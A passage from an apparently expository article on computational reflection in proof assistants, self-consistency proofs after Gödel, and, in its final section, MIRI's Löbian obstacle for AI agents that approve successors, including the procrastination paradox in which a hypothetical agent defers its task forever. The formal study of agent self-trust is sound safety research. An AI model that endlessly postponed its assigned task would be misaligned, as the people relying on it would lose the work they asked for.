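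He also considered theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to write out, such as the sentence H above, whose proofs in T all have more than N symbols. The reflection rule helps with H because T can show, without carrying out an exhaustive search, that the search would prove H. T therefore has a short proof of □H, and the rule then yields H.

But logicians constructed H for this purpose, and Harrison knew of no such theorem from mathematics or verification. He suggested that if one turned up, users could add an axiom to deal with it. A prover with the reflection rule would also have theorems with infeasibly long proofs, and he saw no reason to expect these to come up less often in practice.

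### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005 using Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Its starting point was a proof from the 1990s that relied on a list of 633 map fragments, or configurations. A smallest counterexample to the theorem would have to contain at least one of them, but none can occur in a smallest counterexample. Proving this second fact for a single configuration can involve about 20 million cases. Gonthier proceeded as follows:

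1. He wrote a program, check_reducible, in the small programming language that is part of Coq's logic.
2. He proved in Coq that if the program returns "true" for a configuration, then that configuration cannot occur in a smallest counterexample.
3. For each configuration, he applied this theorem and had Coq run the program to confirm that the answer is "true".

Coq's logic treats a statement about 2 + 2 as identical to the same statement about 4, so the computation in step 3 takes up no space in the written proof, but anyone who rechecks the proof has to repeat the computation. Gonthier reports in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Coq needed an hour for one configuration and three days for the entire proof, while the C programs from the 1990s had taken three hours on the computers of the time.

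Harrison had expected little practical benefit from reflection until people could verify programs that use arrays and shared data. Coq's language has neither arrays nor side effects, so Gonthier designed a different algorithm that uses a form of decision diagram. He found program verification the easiest part of the project. He spent a few months part-time on check_reducible and a few years on the theory of planar maps. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier writes that he would probably not have completed the proof without reflection. He did not compare his proof with a version that used primitive inference, but others soon measured the difference on a smaller problem.

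In *Verifying and reflecting quantifier elimination for Presburger arithmetic*, Chaieb and Nipkow implemented a procedure in Isabelle in two ways. The procedure decides statements about integers that involve addition but no multiplication of variables. On 64 test theorems, the version that used primitive inference took 703 seconds, while the reflective version, which Isabelle translated into ML and ran directly, took 3.48. They agreed with Harrison that this was only a constant factor, but they considered a factor of 200 worth having. Their later article, *Proof Synthesis and Reflection for Linear Arithmetic*, also covered real numbers and found reflection between 10 and 100 times faster.

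### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of space. The Flyspeck project, led by Thomas Hales, completed a formal proof in 2014. Most of it is in HOL Light, an LCF-style prover with ten primitive rules and a kernel of a few hundred lines, according to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*. The proof has four parts:

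| Part | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Primitive inference in HOL Light | About 5 hours |
| Linear programs (optimisation problems) | Primitive inference in HOL Light | Under a day |
| Classification of possible counterexamples | Reflection in Isabelle | Under a day |
| About 1,000 inequalities | Primitive inference in HOL Light | About 5,000 processor hours |

The inequalities require a lot of numerical calculation, the main exception Harrison made. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, notes that his unverified program checked them in about 10 hours, so primitive inference was about 500 times slower. Solovyev and Hales (2013), in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, had estimated that it was 3,000 times slower than a C++ program.

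Alexey Solovyev made the calculation manageable partly by separating search from checking, as Harrison recommended. An ordinary program decided in advance how to divide up each problem, and HOL Light then proved the inequality using that division. He also stored large addition and multiplication tables as theorems so HOL Light could look up results.

This supports Harrison's claim that primitive inference can handle very large computations, but it also shows how much a constant factor can matter. The 5,000 hours would have taken about seven months on one processor, so the team used cloud computing. For the classification, Solovyev's experiments suggest that primitive inference in HOL Light would take about 3,000 hours, compared with less than a day by reflection in Isabelle. Because the proof used two provers, someone had to translate the statement of the Isabelle result into HOL Light by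 hand, and Hales considers this translation the weakest part of the proof.

### Verified procedures in Lean

Lean's users choose between these methods for each proof. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes three commands that work by reflection. With `decide`, the kernel evaluates a verified procedure, which is safe but suitable only for small computations. `native_decide` runs compiled code, and Lean adds an axiom that the result is correct. `bv_decide` uses a verified checker on certificates, which record the steps a solver took to reach its answer. This combines reflection with Harrison's separation of search from checking, because the search needs no verification and the checker replaces a long series of primitive inferences.

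In *PBLean*, Szeider (2026) compared a verified checker of this kind with explicit proofs on problems about Paley graphs. A Paley graph has p points, for certain primes p, numbered from 0 to p − 1. Two points are joined if their difference is a nonzero square modulo p. The task is to prove that every set of a given size contains two joined points.

| Points in the graph | Lines in the solver's certificate | Explicit proof | Verified checker |
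|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35 | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| 29 | 233 | 19.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 37 | 554 | over 60 s | 1.3 s |
| 101 | 62,924 | over 60 s | 200 s |

Szeider stopped the explicit method after 60 seconds, so the table does not show how far it falls behind on the larger graphs. The method's main problem is that Lean builds and stores the whole proof, which exhausts the computer's memory when there are thousands of constraints. An LCF-style prover can discard each step once it has the resulting theorem. These timings show why reflection is more attractive in Lean, but they do not contradict Harrison's claim about HOL, since he had noted that primitive inference was especially inefficient in Nuprl, which also stores its proofs.

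`native_decide` is fast, but it has a drawback that Harrison would have recognised: users have to trust that compiled code gives the same results as the function they verified. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, uses the command for 145 proofs whose calculations the kernel could not evaluate or finish in time, and a single compiler bug could invalidate all of them.

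By contrast, *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) forbids `native_decide` and relies on the kernel alone, though even kernels can have bugs, as Lean's did in July 2026. A number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors, and the conjecture states that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. The proof divides the range into chunks, and the kernel checks each one. This leaves seven pairs, n and n + 2, that might belong to such a triple, beginning with 25 and 27, but the number between them is never powerful.

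Explicit proofs remain practical for simpler work. Rocq's `ring` command proves algebraic identities by reflection, much as Davis and Schwartz proposed. A discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* describes a method that simplifies both sides of an equation and returns an explicit proof that each side equals its simplified form. If the simplified forms match, Lean can combine the two proofs into a proof of the original equation.

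### Reflection without a provability predicate

None of the correctness theorems behind these later proofs has the form D(⌜φ⌝) → □φ. The conclusion of Gonthier's theorem is that a configuration cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, and the conclusion of the theorem behind `bv_decide` is that no assignment of values satisfies a set of conditions. Neither conclusion is about proofs in Coq or Lean, so applying these theorems does not require the reflection rule.

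Chaieb and Nipkow's procedure comes closer to self-inspection because it works on formulas. They defined a data type whose values represent statements of integer arithmetic, and a function that maps each value to the statement it represents. They proved that their procedure never changes whether the represented statement is true. By Tarski's theorem, no such function can cover all of a consistent prover's logic, but a procedure needs one only for the statements it handles.

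Harrison had described this technique in 1995. Boyer and Moore had used it for metafunctions, and Douglas Howe had used it to verify a system for rewriting expressions in Nuprl. Harrison's view that provers can manage without reasoning about their own provability has therefore held up well. But he was wrong to expect little practical benefit from verified procedures, because for large computations the constant factors mattered enough for people to do the extra work.

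## What a system can prove about its own consistency

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one stating that the theory is consistent. A proof of Con(T) in T would therefore do little to reassure anyone who doubted T, so Gödel's second theorem can seem to rule out nothing of value.

The theorem also limits what one theory can prove about another. If U contains T, then T cannot prove that U is consistent, as *what if peano is inconsistent* (2011) notes. Any contradiction in T would also be in U, so by proving U consistent, T would also prove itself consistent. This limit mattered to Hilbert, who hoped to show by simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols that the strong theories of mathematics are consistent. Such a proof could have reassured someone who accepted the simple reasoning but doubted a theory of infinite sets. But the strong theories contain arithmetic,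 so arithmetic cannot prove them consistent.

Artemov (2026) replies differently in *Provability of Consistency*. In his view, a consistency proof has two parts: an argument that mathematicians can follow and judge, and a formal version in T, which confirms that the argument assumes nothing beyond T's axioms. This explains why a self-proof would be informative, although someone who doubts T's axioms would also doubt an argument that relies on them.

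The second theorem applies if T contains enough arithmetic, a program can list T's axioms, and the consistency statement uses a provability predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Weakening induction is not enough to avoid the theorem. Pakhomov (2019), in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*, cites Pudlák's result that the theorem holds for every consistent theory that has a listable set of axioms and contains Robinson arithmetic, which has the basic laws of addition and multiplication but no induction.

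### Finite parts of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, or PA, has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each formula. It proves the consistency of any finite set of them. By Tarski's theorem no formula of PA defines truth for all its sentences, but for each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences with at most n alternations of "for every" and "there is". The proof goes as follows:

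1. Given finitely many axioms, choose n large enough for Trₙ to cover them.
2. If a contradiction followed from these axioms, it would have a proof in which Trₙ covers every line. (Gerhard Gentzen showed how to rewrite proofs in this way.)
3. The axioms are true according to Trₙ, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every line is true.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true according to Trₙ, so there is no such proof.

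If PA is consistent, no finite set of its axioms implies all the others. If one did, PA would prove its own consistency. ZF, the standard theory of sets, has a similar property. Chow (2019) notes in *Forward*, a mailing list message, that for any finite set of ZF's axioms, ZF proves that some structure satisfies them.

Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so PA can prove the consistency of the axioms used in any particular proof. It cannot combine these results into one theorem, because each n needs a different formula Trₙ. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Artemov, 2019) quotes and answers a message in which Richard Kimberly Heck describes this gap. PA proves that, for every n, it proves the consistency of the part of itself with induction limited to level n, but it does not prove that, for every n, this part is consistent.

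### Rosser's and Feferman's definitions

Rosser's predicate ignores a proof of P if a refutation of P has a smaller code. T proves the matching "consistency" statement. It has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code r, so a proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code does not count. T can check the codes up to r one by one, and if T is consistent, none of them belongs to a proof of 0 = 1.

The same check succeeds for many inconsistent theories. Heck points out that it is enough for the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 to come before the first proof of 0 = 1. D2 can also fail under Rosser's definition, so P → Q and P can be provable in Rosser's sense when Q is not. Joining their proofs gives a proof of Q with a larger code, and a refutation of Q might come before it. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that some versions of Rosser's predicate satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3,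 but none satisfies both, since the second theorem would then apply. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs three more versions to show that certain other sets of conditions are also too weak for the theorem.

Feferman kept the usual definition of proof and changed the description of the axioms. An axiom, on his description, is

an axiom x of PA such that no contradiction follows from the axioms of PA with codes up to x.

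If PA is consistent, this description picks out exactly the axioms of PA. PA also proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms that fit the description. A proof of a contradiction would use finitely many of them, and the one with the largest code fits only if no contradiction follows from the axioms up to and including it. For each finite set of its axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent. It therefore proves of each axiom that it fits, so D1 holds. D2 also holds, but D3 fails. No mechanical test can confirm that an axiom fits, because the condition concerns infinitely many possible proofs. PA's proof of this kind of consistency is no evidence that PA is consistent, because the description leaves out any axioms that would lead to a contradiction.

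Karl-Georg Niebergall found a theory that proves its own consistency under a natural description, but no program can list its theorems. Let A be PA with uniform reflection for PA, and let B be PA with every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this test". Niebergall's theory consists of the sentences that A and B both prove, so it is consistent if either of them is. A proves that B is consistent, because a contradiction in B would mean that PA proves a false claim of the form "some number passes this test", which uniform reflection rules out. B proves that A is consistent, because that statement is one of B's axioms. A and B therefore both prove that Niebergall's theory is consistent, so the theory proves it too.

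### Willard's self-verifying theories

Kleene observed that any theory can be made to prove its own consistency by adding one axiom: "No proof of 0 = 1 exists from these axioms together with this sentence." The diagonal construction supplies such a sentence. But if the original theory contains PA, the second incompleteness theorem implies that the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, looked for theories weak enough to include such an axiom and remain consistent.

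Willard's theories use subtraction and division in place of addition and multiplication. These functions never return a number larger than their largest input. The theories can still express "x + y = z" as "z is at least x, and z − x = y", but they may be unable to prove that every pair of numbers has a sum or a product. This blocks the usual proof of the second theorem, which combines shorter proofs into longer ones and requires the theory to prove that the longer proofs' larger codes exist.

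How much a theory must give up depends on what counts as a proof:

- If it does not prove that all products exist, it can still prove that all sums exist and that no "cut-free" proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. Cut-free proofs may not use lemmas.
- To prove the same for ordinary proofs, it must also do without the theorem that all sums exist, and even without the theorem that every number has a successor. Robert Solovay showed that a theory which proves this last fact, along with PA's universal theorems about subtraction and division, cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

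In other respects Willard's theories are strong. They prove a translation, using the new functions, of every PA theorem of the form "all numbers pass this test". They also prove a partial reflection principle, that if a universal sentence P is provable, then P holds for all "tangible" numbers. In one version, x is tangible if x < v − 1 for some number v. Every whole number is tangible, but the theory cannot prove this, because it cannot prove that there is always a larger number. A variant of Löb's theorem prevents the theories from proving the full principle, "if P is provable, then P", for every universal sentence P.

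Willard concedes that the theories are awkward to use. They also include their own consistency as an axiom, and the reason to believe it is Willard's proof, from outside the theories, that adding the axiom introduces no contradiction.

### Pakhomov's weak set theory

Pakhomov's theory, which has no self-referring axiom, describes a hierarchy of sets. The lowest level is empty and each later level consists of all subsets of the one before, so the first six levels have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. The basic axioms are that sets with the same members are equal, that any formula picks out a subset of a given set, and that for every set there is a first level containing all its members. Infinitely many further axioms state that 0 exists, 1 exists, 2 exists, and so on. The theory does not prove that every number has a successor, so Pudlák's result does not apply.

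The idea behind the consistency proof is as follows:

1. Let p be the code of any proof in the theory. It uses finitely many axioms, and those about particular numbers concern only numbers smaller than p.
2. Some finite level of the hierarchy satisfies all these axioms.
3. Numbers in this theory are themselves sets, so if p exists, then so does level p, whose size is roughly an exponential tower of p twos. This leaves enough room to describe the finite level from step 2 and check that it satisfies the axioms.
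4. No contradiction follows from axioms that some structure satisfies, so p is not a proof of a contradiction.

Pakhomov makes this precise using a weak theory of arithmetic with exponentiation. The result does not depend much on how one codes proofs. However, familiar constructions may fail near the top of the hierarchy. For example, the set theory cannot prove that every two sets have a Cartesian product, the set of pairs with one member from each.

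### Artemov's proposal

Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency without any such sacrifice, because Con(PA) is the wrong way to state it. Consistency concerns actual proofs, whose codes are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so he expresses it as a scheme with one sentence for each number n:

n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1.

If PA is consistent, it proves each of these sentences by calculation. Con(PA) is stronger because PA's axioms do not single out the whole numbers. Some structures that satisfy the axioms also contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2, …. In some of these structures, an extra number passes the test for being a proof of 0 = 1, although it codes no actual proof. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) shows that a consistent theory like PA stays consistent if we add both ¬Con(PA) and every sentence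 of the scheme.

To prove a scheme, Artemov requires a program s that returns a proof of the n-th sentence for each n, and a single proof in PA that s always succeeds. He calls the pair a selector proof. A simple example uses the theory T_ω, whose axioms include the consistency statement of every finite stage Tₙ. Each proof in T_ω uses axioms from some stage. Since T_ω has that stage's consistency as an axiom, it can show that the proof does not end in 0 = 1, even though it does not prove Con(T_ω).

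For PA, the program does the following with a number d:

1. If d does not code a proof, return the calculation that shows this.
2. If it does, find an n such that Trₙ covers every line of the proof.
3. Return a proof that the axioms in d are true according to Trₙ, that each step preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so that d does not end in 0 = 1.

PA proves that, for every x, the program s returns the code of a proof of "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". For any particular number, PA can check that proof and so prove the sentence itself. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains that this is why an explicit program is required. If PA proved only that some proof exists for each x, concluding that each sentence is provable would require 1-consistency. Even with s, PA cannot derive "no x is the code of a proof of 0 = 1" from "every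 sentence in the scheme is provable", since that would require uniform reflection. Grobner extends the construction to ZF and many other theories.

Critics do not dispute the mathematics. Chow objects that logicians have long known how to replace Con(PA) with a weaker scheme, and compares the proposal to the results about finite parts. Heck argues that provability of the scheme is too weak to mean much, because even a weak fragment of PA proves that the inconsistent theory PA + 0 = 1 can prove every sentence in its own scheme. A trivial program produces the required proof for each x. If x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the program returns the calculation that verifies this. If x does, the program extends that proof to one of "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", since everything follows from a contradiction.

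Artemov replied that Heck had misread him, and that a selector proof of consistency must come from a genuine mathematical argument, which excludes the trivial program. He added that defenders of the standard view make the same kind of judgement when they reject Rosser's consistency statement as contrived.

A result in Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows how little the formal part establishes. PA has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when PA ⊢ Con(PA) → Con(W). In one direction, suppose that PA has the selector proof and that some x codes a contradiction in W. Then PA proves by calculation that x codes a contradiction, and by the selector proof that it does not, so PA is inconsistent. In the other direction, the trivial program works because if x codes a contradiction in W, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything.

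When W is PA itself, the condition is that if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent. This is trivially true, so any assurance has to come from Artemov's informal argument, which assumes that PA's axioms are true. Anyone can check whether a particular proof ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line, but a doubter wants to know about the proofs that nobody has written yet. The result also limits the method, since it implies that PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. If PA had one, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency. Gadsby takes no side on whether Artemov's scheme expresses consistency, but finds selector proofs useful for showing that one theory is consistent if another is.

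### Circles and infinite chains

If T cannot prove its own consistency, the proof has to come from another theory U, whose consistency then needs a proof in a third theory, and so on. This regress cannot end in a circle. Suppose T proves Con(U) and U proves Con(T). Then T can prove that U proves Con(T). T can also prove that if T were inconsistent, U would prove this by calculation and so be inconsistent itself. Since T proves Con(U), T would also prove Con(T), which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that longer circles fail for the same reason.

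A chain might instead run downwards for ever, with T₀ proving that T₁ is consistent, T₁ proving that T₂ is consistent, and so on. Logicians sometimes say that no computable sequence of consistent theories can do this, but that is false without a further condition. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay established the exact position:

- Some program lists an infinite sequence of sound theories, all extending PA, in which each proves the next one's consistency.
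- No program lists an infinite sequence of consistent theories extending PA for which PA proves the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a simple example that she found with Paul Christiano. It uses ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. Let Tₙ be PA with the following axiom:

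If n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, PA can confirm the "if" part for each n by calculation, so Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). It remains to show that the theories are consistent. Argue first within ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction.
2. The "if" part of Tₙ's axiom is then false, so the axiom adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
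3. Tₙ₋₁ is therefore equivalent to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.

So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that T₀ is inconsistent by calculation, and would therefore prove its own consistency. ZFC cannot do that if it is consistent, so T₀ is consistent. The other theories are consistent too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is inconsistent.

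The second half of the theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose a program lists theories, each consisting of PA plus further axioms, and PA proves that each theory proves the consistency of the next. Let P be the sentence "every theory in the list is inconsistent".

1. Argue in PA, and suppose □P.
2. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By assumption, Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ is inconsistent. This holds for every n, which gives P.
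4. So PA ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ P.

Since PA is sound, every theory in the list is inconsistent.

This argument does not apply to Fallenstein's sequence because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, and so cannot prove that the chain continues forever. Anyone who relies on the whole chain must still assume, without proof, something stronger than PA.

The condition about PA is unnecessary for 2-consistency, a stronger property than consistency. A theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a given test". Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* that no program lists an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. They also showed that such sequences exist for 1-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh found descending sequences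 for 2-consistency that arithmetic can define but no program can list. They add that the known descending sequences for consistency generally depend on self-reference or other artificial devices, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone.

### When adding Con(T) causes a contradiction

Adding Con(T) to T is safe if T is sound, but consistency is not enough. For example, let T be PA + ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is T, but T proves ¬Con(T). Adding Con(T) therefore produces a contradiction, even though Con(T) is true. The reflection rule also makes this kind of theory inconsistent.

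*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) gives 1-consistency as the condition for repeatedly adding a theory's consistency statement to it. A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false claim of the form "some number passes this computable test". Suppose T is 1-consistent but T + Con(T) proves a false claim Q of this form. Then T proves "either T is inconsistent or Q", which is false and equivalent to a claim of the same form, contradicting T's 1-consistency. So T + Con(T) is also 1-consistent, and the same argument applies when its own consistency statement is added.

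### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorems that the human mind is not a machine. Suppose that some machine proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that a person can establish, and let T be its theory. If T is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, but the person can see that G is true, so the machine does not match the person. The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if T is consistent, then G", which T also proves. To conclude G, the person would have to know that T is consistent, and there is no general method for finding out. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* proves that no program can decide which machines have consistent theories. People also make mistakes and sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so they cannot assume that a theory matching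 everything they would assert is consistent. Artemov replies instead that a machine can verify its own consistency by a selector proof, but this depends on his disputed reading of consistency, which the standard reply does not need.

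## Whether an agent must trust its own reasoning to build a successor

An AI that builds another AI, or rewrites its own code, has to judge reasoning that the new system has not done yet. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a case in which Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor with the same standard of proof. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

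### A two-step example

Suppose a robot runs a chemical plant. On Monday it can do nothing, which is harmless, or install a new control program that will choose an action on Tuesday. The robot takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and the new program follows the same rule. Write Safe(b) for "action b causes no harm". To show that installing the program is safe, the robot would like to argue as follows:

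1. T ⊢ for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b). The robot proves this by inspecting the successor's code.
2. T ⊢ for every action b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. T ⊢ for every action b, if the successor takes b, then Safe(b). This follows from lines 1 and 2.

The problem is line 2. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only for actions that it already proves safe. Let b be opening a valve that fills the plant with poisonous gas. If T proved line 2, it would also prove that opening this valve is safe, and the robot could open it on Monday. So if T is sound, T does not prove line 2, and the argument fails.

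If the successor had already found a proof of Safe(b), the robot could check and use it. The obstacle concerns proofs that the successor will find later. The robot could avoid this obstacle by working out in advance what the successor will do in every situation and proving each action safe, but then it would gain little from having a more intelligent successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a parent agent to approve its successor without predicting the successor's individual choices. This is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that an author cannot foresee what a character smarter than the author would do. For example, the programmer of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, but knows that it looks for moves that win. The parent's argument for approving its successor mentions the successor's actions only in general statements that begin "for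 every action b".

### What the parent has to prove

Real agents cannot prove that an action will do no harm, since they are uncertain about the world. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that compares expected utilities instead. The agent has a default action for each situation, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester, which is intelligent but not fully trusted, proposes another action with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

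For such an agent to install a successor that uses a theory T′, it is enough, according to Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, for T to prove four things:

- The successor departs from its own default only when T′ proves that the alternative is at least as good.
- The successor's default is at least as good as the parent's.
- Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true.
- The parent's action really will install this successor.

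The last condition is unrealistic, because a cosmic ray or another agent might interfere. Soares shows that the parent does not need this condition if the successor's default still does at least as well on average after allowing for the chance that installation fails. He gives the example of Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build and program other robots. So uncertainty about the world does not by itself prevent approval. When T′ is T, the condition about the truth of what T′ proves cannot hold.

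An agent also faces this problem if it keeps the same code. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that leaves itself unchanged is choosing an identical successor, so it may be unable to justify relying on its own later decisions.

### A weaker theory for each generation

The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. Then T₇ proves that whatever T₆ proves about the safety of an action is true, so an agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆. That successor can approve one using T₅, and so on. The seventh successor uses T₀, and this argument cannot justify an eighth.

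The chain of successors still ends if the first agent starts at an infinite stage. An agent that uses T_ω must give its successor Tₙ for some finite n, and after that only n further steps are possible. Starting at a larger ordinal also allows only finitely many steps, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

Later generations also lose mathematical ability. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic instead of ZFC, T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem but T₀ does not. An agent using T₀ would have to reject an action whose safety depends on that theorem, even though its parent could have approved it.

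An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors of its own kind without such a decline, as identical tiles can cover a floor.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too readily can fail in the opposite way. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave it for the next step, when it will have the same code and face the same choice. It presses the button unless it has a proof that it will do so later.

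Let Pressed(n) mean that the agent presses the button at step n or later. Suppose that T contained its own reflection schema, □P → P for every P. T could then argue:

1. At step n + 1, the agent either presses the button or has a proof of Pressed(n + 2).
2. If it presses, Pressed(n + 1) is true.
3. If it has a proof of Pressed(n + 2), then Pressed(n + 2) is true by the reflection schema, and so is Pressed(n + 1).
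4. Either way, Pressed(n + 1) is true, so the agent can safely wait at step n.

The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

A theory with its own reflection schema is inconsistent, so it could justify any mistake. But the reasoning in the paradox is tempting even to someone who has never heard of Löb's theorem, and it only requires the agent to have enough trust in its later conclusions. Versions of the paradox also caused trouble for two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

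If T is ZFC, line 3 fails. The agent has no proof that it will press the button later, so it presses it now. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. They conclude that a good repair must let an agent approve sensible successors without letting it put off a task forever.

### Partial repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, so agents never run out of theories. Let Tₙ be Peano arithmetic with the following axiom for each formula φ:

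If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then φ(x) is true for every x such that Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x).

If ZF is consistent, Tₙ can prove the "if" part by calculation and so trust everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves. But if T₀ could prove the "if" part for every n, it could turn its own proofs into proofs in T₁. It would then trust itself, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in T₀, so T₀ proves that the "if" part fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is in fact consistent, the theories are consistent too, but this theorem is false. An agent could still rely on their theorems that all numbers pass some mechanical test, since a consistent theory containing arithmetic proves no false statement of this form, but it could not rely on their theorems that something will eventually happen.

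Fallenstein's infinite chain of sound theories, discussed earlier, avoids the false theorem because each theory proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough for Tₙ to prove that if Tₙ₊₁ proves that all numbers pass some mechanical test, then they do. If some number failed the test, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that failure by calculation, and so would be inconsistent.

"For every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t" has this form if a computer could simulate the world. "The agent will eventually press the button" does not, so the trust does not extend to the promise that causes procrastination. Fallenstein and Soares also use the sequence for an agent that adds up rewards over an infinite future, provided it gives later rewards less and less weight. To say that an action is at least as good as the default, they use the following statement:

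For all times s and t, the action's total reward up to s, plus the most it could earn afterwards, is at least the default's total reward up to t.

If the rewards and weights are computable fractions with a computable total weight, a machine can check this for any given s and t. But the repair covers only goals of this kind, and its justification still assumes that ZFC is consistent.

Another repair, model polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to arithmetic, standing for an unspecified whole number, and the following axiom for each formula φ:

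If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Here T includes these axioms, and they cause no contradiction. They are trivially true when κ = 0. If they are true when κ = n, then everything T proves is true when κ = n, which makes the axioms true when κ = n + 1. So they are true for every whole number κ.

Now let each agent act only on a proof that its action leads to no harm for κ steps. A parent can approve a successor with the same rule:

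1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts one step later, and only with a proof that its action leads to no harm for κ steps.
3. By the new axiom, the successor's action leads to no harm for κ − 1 steps.
4. If installing the successor causes no harm during the first step, there is no harm for κ steps in all.

The parent's promise covers one step more than it can infer from the successor's proof, and the first step is the extra one. Since κ can be any number, someone outside the system can conclude that the agents' actions are safe for any number of steps. But it is unclear what κ means to the agent, and the method suits goals about avoiding harm better than goals about eventually completing a task.

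In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle of this kind in HOL. Kumar's team then tried to build a working model in Botworld. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports Kumar's view that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team built much of the groundwork and learned more about what the proof and a prototype agent would require.

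### Agents that do not rely on proofs

The simplest objection is to the premise that an agent acts only on proofs. It appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The foundation gathered these reviews, which include reviews of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, while considering a grant to MIRI.

An outside expert reviewed the paper favourably, knew of no earlier system that supported such reasoning to any chosen depth in a general-purpose prover, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that the paper included neither a self-updating program nor an executable proof checker inside HOL.

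Open Philanthropy's two internal reviewers admired the technical work but doubted the problem would matter in practice. One thought an agent reasoning with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use, but did not consider the question closed. The other expected AI systems to use logic where it helped, but not to base their decisions on theorems.

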